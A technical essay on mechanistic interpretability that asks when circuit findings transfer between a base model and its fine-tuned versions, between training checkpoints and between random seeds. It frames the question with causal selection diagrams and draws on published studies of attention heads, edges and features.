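*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic. Goat-7B's developers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to each. FLoat-7B's training could change every weight.

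Each test prompt describes seven objects in seven lettered boxes, and the model must name the object in one box. Guessing among the objects gives 14% accuracy. Llama-7B answered 66% of prompts correctly. The two arithmetic models answered 82% correctly, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes.

To find the circuit behind this, Prakash and colleagues searched over attention heads. (An attention layer has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens separately.) They used path patching, which replaces the signal passing from one component to another with the signal from a prompt about other boxes and objects. If the correct answer has probability $p$ normally and $p'$ after the patch, the path's score is $(p'-p)/p$, and they kept the paths with the most negative scores. After they had dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 remained, in four groups:

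1. Five "structure readers" act at the first mention of the queried box and gather information about that part of the prompt.
2. Twenty "position detectors" pick this up at the box's label in the question.
3. Seven "position transmitters" carry it to the last token.
4. Forty "value fetchers" use it to attend to the correct object and copy that object to the output.

The middle groups of heads carry the object's position in the list. When Prakash and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from a prompt whose answer was third in the list, the model tended to name the third object in the original prompt.

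They then ran the same 72 heads in all four models, holding every other head at its average output. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's. The last column gives the accuracy of a larger circuit, which they found later by repeating the search in Goat-7B.

| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B's 72 heads | Faithfulness of the 72 heads | Goat-7B's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
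| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the finding that these 72 heads account for most of the performance clearly carries over to the fine-tuned models. Of Goat-7B's gain of 16 points, 7 appear with the original 72 heads alone, and the other 9 require additional heads. Even the 7 points need not come from changes inside the 72 heads, because the test leaves every MLP running and fine-tuning may have changed those heads' inputs.

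The searches in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B each gave 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues describe both circuits as rough supersets of the original and conclude that fine-tuning adds components. But by their counts, each circuit has only 54 of the original 72 heads in the same group. (Five of those missing from Goat-7B's value fetchers appear among its position transmitters.) The table's last column also casts doubt on their conclusion, because Goat-7B's circuit reaches 0.77 in Llama-7B, well above the 0.66 of both the original circuit and the whole model. So the extra heads, taken together, were already useful for this task before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some heads outside the circuit work against the correct answer in the base model.

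Effect sizes transfer less well than the list of heads. Removing each model's own value fetchers from the full network leaves an accuracy of 0.19 in Llama-7B, 0.41 in Goat-7B and 0.51 in FLoat-7B, even though the two tuned models lose 68 heads and the base loses 40. Applying the base model's ablation result to the tuned models would badly overestimate the damage.

### Patching from one model into another

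To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary patching moves activations between two prompts in one model, whereas this method moves them between two models on one prompt:

1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and record the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt and overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the recorded numbers.
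3. Let Llama-7B's remaining layers compute as usual, and check the answer.

Patching only the value fetchers (56 heads for Goat-7B and 60 for FLoat-7B) raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the tuned model in both cases. Patching the position transmitters gave a substantial part of the gain. The experiment also supports matching heads by position, since the tuned models' activations would help Llama-7B little if fine-tuning had changed the axes along which these heads write.

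We can now locate the selection nodes fairly precisely. Suppose the value fetchers compute $v = f(z)$ from their input $z$ in the base model, and $v^* = f^*(z^*)$ in the tuned model. The patch performs $do(v = v^*)$ in the base model. If this recovers the whole gain, the gain requires a change in $f$ or in whatever produces $z$, but no change after the value fetchers. The patch can't distinguish a change in $f$ from a change in what produces $z$, because $v^*$ depends on both $f^*$ and $z^*$.

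A two-step chain shows the ambiguity. Let the base compute $h = x$, $k = h$ and $y = k$. One tuned version changes the first step to $h = 2x$, and another changes the second to $k = 2h$. Patching $k$ from either version into the base gives $y = 2x$. Patching $h$ gives $y = 2x$ with the first version but $y = x$ with the second. So an experimenter has to patch at successive stages, and a selection node lies between the last stage that fails to recover the gain and the first that recovers it.

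By this reasoning, the box-tracking gain has at least two sources. Patching the position transmitters helps, so some relevant difference lies in those heads or before them. Patching them doesn't recover the whole gain, so another difference lies either in the value fetchers themselves or on a route that bypasses the transmitters. For example, the value fetchers also read from the object's own token, where the tuned model's earlier layers may have built a better representation. Copying the tuned heads' weights into the base model, instead of their outputs, would compute $f^*(z)$ and distinguish a change in the heads from a change in their input.

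### Tasks that the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025). They fine-tuned models on arithmetic that the base versions mostly got wrong. In their main experiments, which used the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

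Their circuits consist of edges, the connections between components, as well as nodes, the components themselves. The method, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, estimates the effect of patching every edge without actually patching each one. For an edge whose activation is $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the normal prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on an altered one, the score is

$$\left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{T}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L \right|,$$

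the change in activation multiplied by the average sensitivity of the loss $L$ at $m = 5$ points between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges and repeated the search at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. They then counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit at each step, relative to the number in the first circuit.

Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers stayed nearly the same. The pattern also held under full fine-tuning, with two alternatives to LoRA, and in two larger models from other families. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components into a new circuit.

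They explain the disagreement by the choice of task. When a base model already does a task fairly well, or the fine-tuning data is general, training mostly strengthens existing mechanisms. When the base model does badly and the data is specific to the task, training has to build new ones. That's plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues counted attention heads and never compared the full sets of edges. By their own counts the circuit more than doubled in size, which is a substantial structural change. The base model also had plenty of room to improve on the box task, where its accuracy was 66%.

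### How much of the edge change comes from the method

Some of the gap between edges and nodes would arise in almost any comparison of this kind, because a node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. Suppose a node has five edges in the circuit and each drops out independently with probability 0.3. Then 30% of the edges disappear on average, but the node loses all five only about 0.2% of the time.

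The cut-off can also turn small changes in score into changes in the circuit. Suppose four edges have scores of 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and the method keeps the top two. If fine-tuning moves the second score to 0.495 and the third to 0.505, the third edge replaces the second, although no score has moved by more than about 3%. Because the size of the circuit is fixed, an edge whose own score hasn't changed can also drop out when other scores rise.

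Edge scores are also a problem for selection diagrams because each score depends on the whole network. In the reweighted network from the worked examples, only the output function changes, from $2h_1 + h_2$ to $3h_1 + h_2$. The edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ still becomes more important, because the output is now more sensitive to $h_1$. A change marked by one selection node near the output can alter the scores of edges all the way back to the input, so an edge's score can change even when the mechanism it feeds into does not.

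Circuits are unstable even within a single network, where no selection nodes are needed. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the circuits GPT-2 small uses to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. The circuits also changed when a fresh batch of prompts was drawn from the same distribution. Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced part of this variation to the score used to rank edges. The score weights all the steps between the two prompts equally, regardless of how far the activation moves in each step, so it can rank a less important edge above a more important one. Their corrected score gave circuits that were at least as stable, and usually more stable.

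Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found the same fragility in GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Even the exact effects of patching varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and selecting edges amplified the variation.

Resampling probably isn't the main cause of the changes that Wang and colleagues report, since they used a fixed fifth of each dataset to find circuits. But if a new batch of prompts moves many edges across the cut-off, a small change in weights presumably can too. When they altered the prompts, the circuits of trained models were much more stable than those of a randomly initialised one. However, their change rates count every edge that crosses the cut-off. A useful baseline would be the rate at which edges enter or leave the circuit of an unchanged model when its prompts vary slightly.

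There is also some evidence that the changed edges mean something. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers with the most edge changes and gave LoRA more capacity there. On the sums up to 300, this reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked the five layers at random. It also beat a uniform version of LoRA with more trainable weights, which reached 78.4%. So edge changes seem to identify layers where training has more to do. (It's also possible that extra capacity in the middle layers helps regardless of edges, which a random choice of layers doesn't rule out.)

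### A new edge as a changed mechanism or a changed graph

If some of these new edges are real, we have to decide how to interpret them, because selection diagrams assume that both populations share a causal graph.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, so the base model's complete computation graph already has every arrow in the tuned model's. If the base model computes $y = 2h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$ and the tuned model computes $y = 2h_1 + h_2$, both functions have the same arguments and only a coefficient differs. The apparent new edge from $h_2$ to $y$ is therefore a change in the mechanism for $y$, and the diagram has a selection node on $y$.

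But researchers usually want to reason with a circuit, which leaves out arrows that hardly matter. The tuned model's circuit has an arrow from $h_2$ to $y$ that the base model's circuit lacks, so the graphs differ. Pearl and Bareinboim cover such cases in a footnote: the analyst starts from the target's graph and adds selection nodes in the usual way, as long as this creates no loops. They exclude the case where the source has all of the target's arrows and some extra ones, which they say needs a more elaborate representation.

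If fine-tuning only adds edges, the footnote covers transport from the base to the tuned model and excludes transport from the tuned model to the base. A variant of the earlier example about medical warnings shows why the direction matters. Let $z$ again be the feature, and let $w$ be the wording of the prompt, urgent ($w=1$) on half of all prompts. Independently of the wording, 90% of prompts are about medicine. In the base model the feature is present on every medical prompt. Fine-tuning makes it depend on wording too, so it is present only on medical prompts with urgent wording. With some component patched, both models add a warning to their answer at the rate

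$$0.2 + 0.3z + 0.4w.$$

When the tuned model is the source, the wording is always urgent if the feature is present, so the rate is 0.9. If the feature is absent, the rate is about 0.24. The base model's graph has no arrow from wording to the feature, so a diagram drawn from that graph permits reweighting by the feature alone. Reweighting gives a predicted rate of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.24 \approx 0.83$ for the base model, but the true rate is $0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.67$. The prediction is wrong because the tuned model's rates include the effect of wording, which is tied to the feature by an extra arrow that the diagram omits.

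The repair is to put the edges of both networks into one graph. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, define a selection diagram in this way for medical data and treat an arrow missing from one population as a difference in the function it points to. In the example, the combined graph has the arrow from wording to the feature, and the analyst can see that reweighting must use both. Even so, the two directions aren't equally easy:

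- From the base to the tuned model, all combinations of feature and wording occur in the source. Weighting their rates by the tuned model's frequencies gives $0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.535$, which is correct.
- From the tuned model to the base, the source never has the feature on a plainly worded prompt, though 45% of the base's prompts are of this kind. The researcher has to write the feature into the tuned model's activations to measure that rate.

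Lelova and colleagues point out another asymmetry. Their method uses passive data from the target in place of an experiment there, provided the analyst adjusts for enough variables to remove confounding in the target's graph. If we swap the source and target, that condition applies to a different graph and may fail, even though the effect within each group is the same in both populations.

Interpretability researchers often want to learn about a base model from its tuned version, which is harder than the reverse. Prakash and colleagues suggest doing this to find out how the base does a task, especially when the base does it too poorly to study directly. This needs some care, because in their results Goat-7B's circuit recovers 99% of Goat-7B's accuracy but 117% of the accuracy of its base, Llama-7B. Llama-7B has heads outside the circuit that lower its accuracy.

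Combining two graphs can create loops, but combining the graphs of a base model and its fine-tuned version does not, because every arrow in both runs from an earlier layer to a later one. The full computation graph always works as the combined graph, but it is very dense, and after ordinary fine-tuning nearly every component may need a selection node.

### Sparse and low-rank updates

Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only slightly, but this doesn't imply that the change of mechanism is local, because the number of changed weights is not the number of changed mechanisms.

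A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has a matrix of 10,000 weights. Changing only the 100 weights on the diagonal alters 1% of the matrix but changes the function for every output. If the variables are the individual outputs, the diagram needs 100 selection nodes. A rank-one update, such as a ROME edit, can alter all 10,000 weights, but it changes the layer's output only for inputs with a component along one direction. If the variables are the output's components along suitably chosen axes, the diagram needs only one selection node.

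Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its outputs, produces changes of the diagonal kind. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after this stage. Ignoring differences of up to 0.00001, they found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had stayed the same. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of this training.

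The changed weights were spread over almost every matrix in every layer, with only the normalisation layers nearly untouched. The updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank in the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank. So despite the sparsity, nearly every attention and MLP component still gets a node in the selection diagram. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6–15% of weights unchanged.

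Sparsity might still help with models that don't exist yet, if the changed weights were predictable. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied the random seed between two runs, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. This overlap helps predict which weights will change, but not nearly well enough to rule out a selection node on any particular component.

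LoRA updates have low rank by design, but developers usually apply them to many layers, and each of those layers needs a node. Small updates can also have large effects. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the smallest version of LoRA trained 0.11% as many weights as the model has. It raised accuracy on two-step arithmetic from 0.9% to 59.6%, and on the sums up to 300 from 18% to 73%.

If an exact diagram has selection nodes almost everywhere, it justifies transporting very few findings from one model to the other. In practice, researchers need an approximate diagram, with nodes only where the difference between the models changes a particular experimental result by more than some tolerance. Cross-model patching is one way to look for those places. A component may need a node for one finding but not another, because the effect of the difference depends on the experiment and the prompts.

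### Models whose original mechanism is known

In all these models, researchers had to discover the original mechanism before they could study what fine-tuning did to it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by using Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. They fine-tuned the compiled model to count "b" instead. In some of the training data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so adding a constant to the count of a's gave the correct answer.

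If the constant is 1 and $c$ is the internal count of a's, the shortcut changes $y = c$ to $y = c + 1$. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. A selection diagram would represent it with a single selection node on the output, since the counting mechanism is unchanged. Setting $c$ to 5 would give an output of 5 before fine-tuning and 6 after.

The attention patterns support this reading. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each weight update), the compiled model still attended to the a's. It attended elsewhere only when the learning rate was larger and the shortcut didn't work on the fine-tuning data. Whether the change is local therefore depends on the data and the learning rate. This may partly explain why Prakash and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree.

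Jain and colleagues found similar results in models that had learned to count through ordinary training. When these models had seen very few examples of counting b's before fine-tuning, removing just 5–15 neurons from the tuned model restored its ability to count a's and lowered its performance on the new task. A simple linear classifier could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. With the larger learning rate, the count of a's became harder to recover.

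This is good evidence that a small part of the network was masking the old ability. It's weaker evidence about where the two models differ, because Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal best restored the old task. As with weight edits, an intervention can restore a behaviour without being made where the models differ. Gradient descent may have altered many other weights, and the exact diagram would have a node for each component that changed.

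Retraining on the old task gives a separate check. When the old skill was of little real use for the new task, models that had lost the old task relearned it in about 3,000 steps, a fairly modest advantage over the 4,500 steps taken by a model that had never been able to count a's. When the model had seen plenty of the new task before fine-tuning, relearning took only 100–1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues also took small language models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop producing plot twists. After one fine-tuning procedure, only 12% of stories still had a twist, the same share as in a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 44% or 56% in the fine-tuned model, depending on the learning rate, and to 31% in the control. The fine-tuned models could evidently still build a twist when they had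 almost stopped writing them, so the result of an experiment on the twist-building mechanism in the base model may well hold in a tuned model whose outputs show no sign of it.

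## Two checkpoints from one training run

Two checkpoints from one training run look even easier to compare than a base model and its fine-tuned version. They share an architecture, a seed and a training corpus, and the only training factor that differs is the number of steps. Head 6 of layer 4 in the later checkpoint developed from the same head in the earlier one, so matching units by position seems safe.

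But nearly every weight changes at every step. In the worked example, one training example changed all four weights of a two-unit network. Pythia is a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per model. Each step of its pre-training uses about two million tokens, and almost every weight affects the error on some of those tokens. The exact diagram therefore has a selection node on nearly every component, whether the checkpoints are from consecutive steps or from the first and last. As with fine-tuned models, only an approximate diagram is useful.

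### Heads change while the algorithm persists

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through all 300 billion tokens of their training. Earlier work had mostly used toy models or much shorter training, in which components seemed to stay put once they had formed. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured behaviour alone in models of up to 12 billion. They used four tasks:

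- indirect object identification, where the model must name Mary after reading that John and Mary went out and John gave a drink to someone;
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name;
- completing the end year of a war with a year later than its start;
- making a verb agree with its subject.

At each checkpoint they scored edges with the same gradient method as Wang and colleagues, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

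Individual attention heads gained and lost functions during training, while performance on the tasks held steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a "name mover", which attends to the correct name and copies it, after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped doing this at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main "successor head", which promotes the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday. It lost this behaviour late in training, just as head 0 of layer 11 gained it.

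Tigges and colleagues give no total for such changes, but they report the overlap between circuits, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. At every checkpoint some components were swapped, though the overlap with the final circuit rose over training and circuits in larger models were generally steadier. The circuit for pronouns still changed considerably late in training.

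To judge whether the algorithm persisted, they took only the first task and worked out the final circuit in three stages. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A", and duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name. A second group of heads passes this information on. Name movers then copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads push down the repeated one. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues sorted heads into these types afresh with functional tests and ablations. For each stage they then computed

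$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads of the expected types}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could affect this stage}}.$$

If the model had switched to another method, heads of other types would have accounted for more of the effect and the ratio would have dropped. The ratio generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage, and it did not shift suddenly when heads changed roles. This held at every checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model after the circuit had formed, and at the roughly one-third of checkpoints tested in larger models.

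This is good evidence that the types of head and their order persist for this one task. It's weaker evidence that the mechanisms stay the same. If the name movers account for 7 units of effect out of 10 at one checkpoint and 14 out of 20 at another, their share is 70% both times, even though their effect has doubled.

### Stronger, moved or new

Let two heads read an input $x$ and let the output be $y = h_1 + h_2$. Define the role variable $r = h_1 + h_2$, the total signal that the heads deliver. Three changes between checkpoints then look like this:

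| Change | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Nodes on heads | Node on the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism grows stronger | $h_1 = x,\; h_2 = 0$ | $h_1 = 2x,\; h_2 = 0$ | $h_1$ | yes |
| Role moves to another head | $h_1 = x,\; h_2 = 0$ | $h_1 = 0,\; h_2 = x$ | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | no |
| Mechanism appears | $h_1 = 0,\; h_2 = 0$ | $h_1 = x,\; h_2 = 0$ | $h_1$ | yes |

A selection node represents strengthening well. As in the doubled network, setting $h_1$ to a fixed number gives the same output at both checkpoints. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a real 14-million-parameter model whose induction heads kept their role throughout training while their strength varied.

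When the role moves from one head to another, the head-level diagram is correct but misleading, because its two selection nodes make it look as if two unrelated mechanisms had changed. Ablating $h_1$ removes the output at the earlier checkpoint but has no effect at the later one. Setting $r$ to 0, by writing zeros into both heads, makes the output 0 at both checkpoints. This result carries over from one checkpoint to the other because the role-level diagram has no selection nodes.

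However, that diagram can't be used to predict what ablating a particular head will do, and someone still has to find out which heads fill the role at the target checkpoint. Leaving out the selection node also requires assuming that the role's function is exactly the same at both checkpoints, which a steady ratio doesn't establish.

The last row has the same nodes as the first, so the diagram doesn't show whether a mechanism has just appeared or has doubled in strength.

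### How far roles migrate

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) report larger counts than Tigges and colleagues in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which studies verb agreement across a distractor, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Pythia-1B got 99.0% of test pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, step 143,000. Between those steps, the task shifted from one attention head to another. Each head's score below is the lower of two percentages. The first is how much of the preference for the correct verb disappears when the head's output is replaced with its average. The second is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when the head's output is replaced with its output on the sentence with the opposite grammatical number.

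| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Anyone who applied the step-2,000 result to the finished model would ablate a head that hardly matters. The leading head also changed in six of ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the top three changed in all ten. (Two of the six had suffered sudden jumps in loss during training.)

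The neurons that process the subject were more stable. In Pythia-1B, the number of neurons needed for half of the effect fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the end of training, but 18 of the 21 needed at step 18,000 were still in the set at the end. Many of these neurons switched from one head's route to the other's. A neuron can switch routes without changing its own mechanism, because the switch happens when a different head reads its output.

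Even here, the role changed as it moved between heads. At step 2,000, the old head took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject. By the end, the new head also took a good part of it from the preposition ("to" in the example). A graph with only the subject's number and the verb could be the same for both checkpoints, but if the graph includes the preposition, the later checkpoint has an extra arrow. An experiment that patches that route would find an effect only late in training.

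A head can also leave a role on paper and remain in the mechanism. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head in three models, each with about a billion active parameters, for the attention pattern of an induction head. The heads that passed when the pattern first appeared overlapped with the final set by only 0.29 to 0.33. In one model this was because heads joined and none left. In the other two, strong early heads dropped out, with two different outcomes:

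- In Pythia-1B, the heads that dropped out came to attend to the first token regardless of content, and ablating them at the end had no clear effect.
- In OLMoE, one early head lost the induction pattern completely, yet ablating it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points from a baseline of only 4–5%. It had become a duplicate-token head, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and so does an earlier step of the same job.

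An alignment map based only on the attention pattern would have excluded this second head from the mechanism. Xu had only one training run per model, so what happens to each head is probably due to chance.

A head's effect sometimes reverses during training. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), one head of layer 7 helped with a task early on, another was prominent at step 3,000, and a third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the score. The circuit needed for 80% of the effect shrank from 24 components to 13 over training.

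Turnover seems to depend on how specialised a role is. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced factual recall through 40 snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and its final version. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. Heads with a general role stayed fairly constant. The sets of heads active only for the answers to particular facts had an overlap of 0.2 between the last snapshot and the finished model, but about two-thirds of training lay between the two. MLPs were more stable than heads. Heads near the threshold probably inflate the measured turnover, as with circuits found by a cut-off.

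Migration doesn't always happen. In Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the five induction heads of a 124-million-parameter model kept their role when training continued for 8,000 steps on a similar corpus. That model and the 14-million-parameter one are both much smaller than the models where Xu found turnover, but these few cases can't show that size is the reason.

### Features that appear, rotate and fade

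Researchers can follow features instead of heads. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to build a dictionary of features shared across 32 snapshots of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each feature has its own vector at every snapshot, and the vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present.

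Some features existed in the random starting network, dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. That is close to the maximum, because 11 of the 32 snapshots come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms then and lasts to the end covers 66%. Few features vanished soon after forming, at least in the middle layers that Ge and colleagues studied most closely.

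The features' directions were less constant. Before step 1,000, a typical feature's direction was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards. It then turned slowly, and its final direction still clearly resembled the one just after step 1,000.

A rotation is like the role migration in the table, except that a feature moves to a new direction instead of a role moving to a new head. The feature can keep its causes and effects while the numbers that represent it change, as in the rotated two-unit network. The diagram may then not need a selection node on the feature, if each checkpoint has its own alignment map.

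Using a feature's direction from an early checkpoint in a later one can be as harmful as deleting the feature. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features by when they fire. About 50 features in each model were stable over most of training. What they fire on was largely settled by step 1,000, but their directions still had little relation to the final ones. When the researchers put the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionary, prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats (the usual unit of that loss) in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one. Ablating the features raised it by 0.90 and 0.52. A steering vector taken from an early checkpoint could fail in the same way on a later one, even if both checkpoints have the feature.

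Claims that features appear or disappear between checkpoints need more caution when each checkpoint has its own dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two dictionaries for the same model, Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Some apparent changes may therefore reflect differences between the dictionaries rather than changes in the network. Using one dictionary for both checkpoints largely avoids this problem.

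A feature can also stay in place while its importance changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) estimates how much each feature in a shared dictionary contributes to verb agreement at three checkpoints, and expresses each feature's three effects as shares of their total. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The preposition feature may be a new mechanism, or it may have existed earlier with nothing downstream that used it for agreement. The shares don't distinguish these cases, and in the second case the selection node belongs on the downstream components.

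### Induction heads as a test case

Induction heads are the best-known example of a mechanism that appears abruptly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during the same short period of training in which models gain most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In Xu's data, the head that was Pythia-1B's strongest induction head at the end of training attended to the correct token 4 times as strongly as to others after 1.1 billion training tokens, and 172 times as strongly after 6.3 billion.

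Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends on the choice of variables. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a small transformer to 19 quantities. Three of them grow large, and together they carry out exactly the steps of an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged in much the same way, and slightly sooner. The arrows were therefore already in the computation graph, and training increased three existing coefficients. As a simplified illustration, suppose the head's effect is the product of three strengths. If each rises from 0.1 to 1, the effect rises from 0.001 to 1, so a tenfold increase in three existing weights appears as a new mechanism when the variables describe behaviour.

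Selection nodes on those three places describe the change correctly, but they allow very little transport. Before the transition, no activation stands for "the token that came next last time", so the alignment map has no activation to match to it. An experimenter could still write the later checkpoint's activations into the earlier one, but the components that should read them may not have formed yet. If the two checkpoints are on either side of step 1,000, most feature directions will also have turned by nearly 90 degrees.

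The earlier checkpoint may also have used a different method. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small two-layer transformers whose loss falls suddenly when induction heads form in the second layer. Before that, first-layer heads reduced the loss through their direct connection to the output, but by the end of training they no longer did. Each checkpoint then relies on a path that the other hardly uses, so neither circuit contains the other. A combined graph can hold both paths, but the analyst has to measure each path's effect at the target checkpoint.

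One can at least predict which side of the transition a checkpoint is on. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple equation that uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads form. Model size does not affect the timing, but the heads form only if pairs of tokens repeat often and reliably enough in the data. Researchers can therefore use training factors to rule out some transfers before inspecting either checkpoint, or even before training the model.

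The timing of the transition also depends on whether we look at attention heads or features. In the models that Tigges and colleagues studied, induction heads mostly emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Ge and colleagues found that features specific to induction mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, well after features that track the previous token. Checkpoints at steps 5,000 and 100,000 may therefore both have induction heads, while many of the later checkpoint's induction features have no counterpart in the earlier one.

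## Two networks that differ only in their random seed

Matching components by position is at least a sensible start for two checkpoints from one run, because they share a history. Two networks trained from different seeds have the same architecture, corpus and number of training steps, but they start from different random weights and usually train on the data in a different order. Head 6 of layer 4 in one network is therefore no more closely related to head 6 of layer 4 in the other than to any other head in that layer.

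In the larger graph that includes training factors, the seed is an outside input that developers always draw from the same distribution. So if the source and the target are two large groups of networks trained by the same recipe, the diagram has no selection nodes. An effect averaged over the first group holds in the second, just as the average result of a trial on a random half of a city's patients holds for the other half. But interpretability researchers mostly study one network and then want to know about one other, which is more like treating one patient and predicting what will happen to the next. They need to know how much the effect varies between seeds and which component of the second network to intervene on.

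### Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged

Some of the variation between seeds is only a difference in labelling. A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same on every input, like the swap and the rotation of the two-unit network. Real networks have many symmetries, and different parts of a network have different ones.

Take a hidden layer $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ whose output is $y = Vh$. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

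- Reordering the neurons works, provided the rows of $W$ and $b$ and the columns of $V$ all move together.
- Rescaling works for any positive factor $c$, because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes nothing downstream.
- Rotation fails, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive $(1, -1)$, ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. The rotation from the two-unit example turns $(1,-1)$ into $(0, \sqrt2)$, which ReLU leaves alone, and undoing the rotation gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. (The two-unit network had no ReLU, which is why rotating it did no harm.)

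Many recent language models use a gated layer, in which each neuron multiplies a gate value by a weighted sum of its inputs. In such a layer, we can also rescale the weighted sum by a negative factor. Flipping the sign of the sum and of the neuron's outgoing weights turns the neuron's positive activations negative without changing the model's output.

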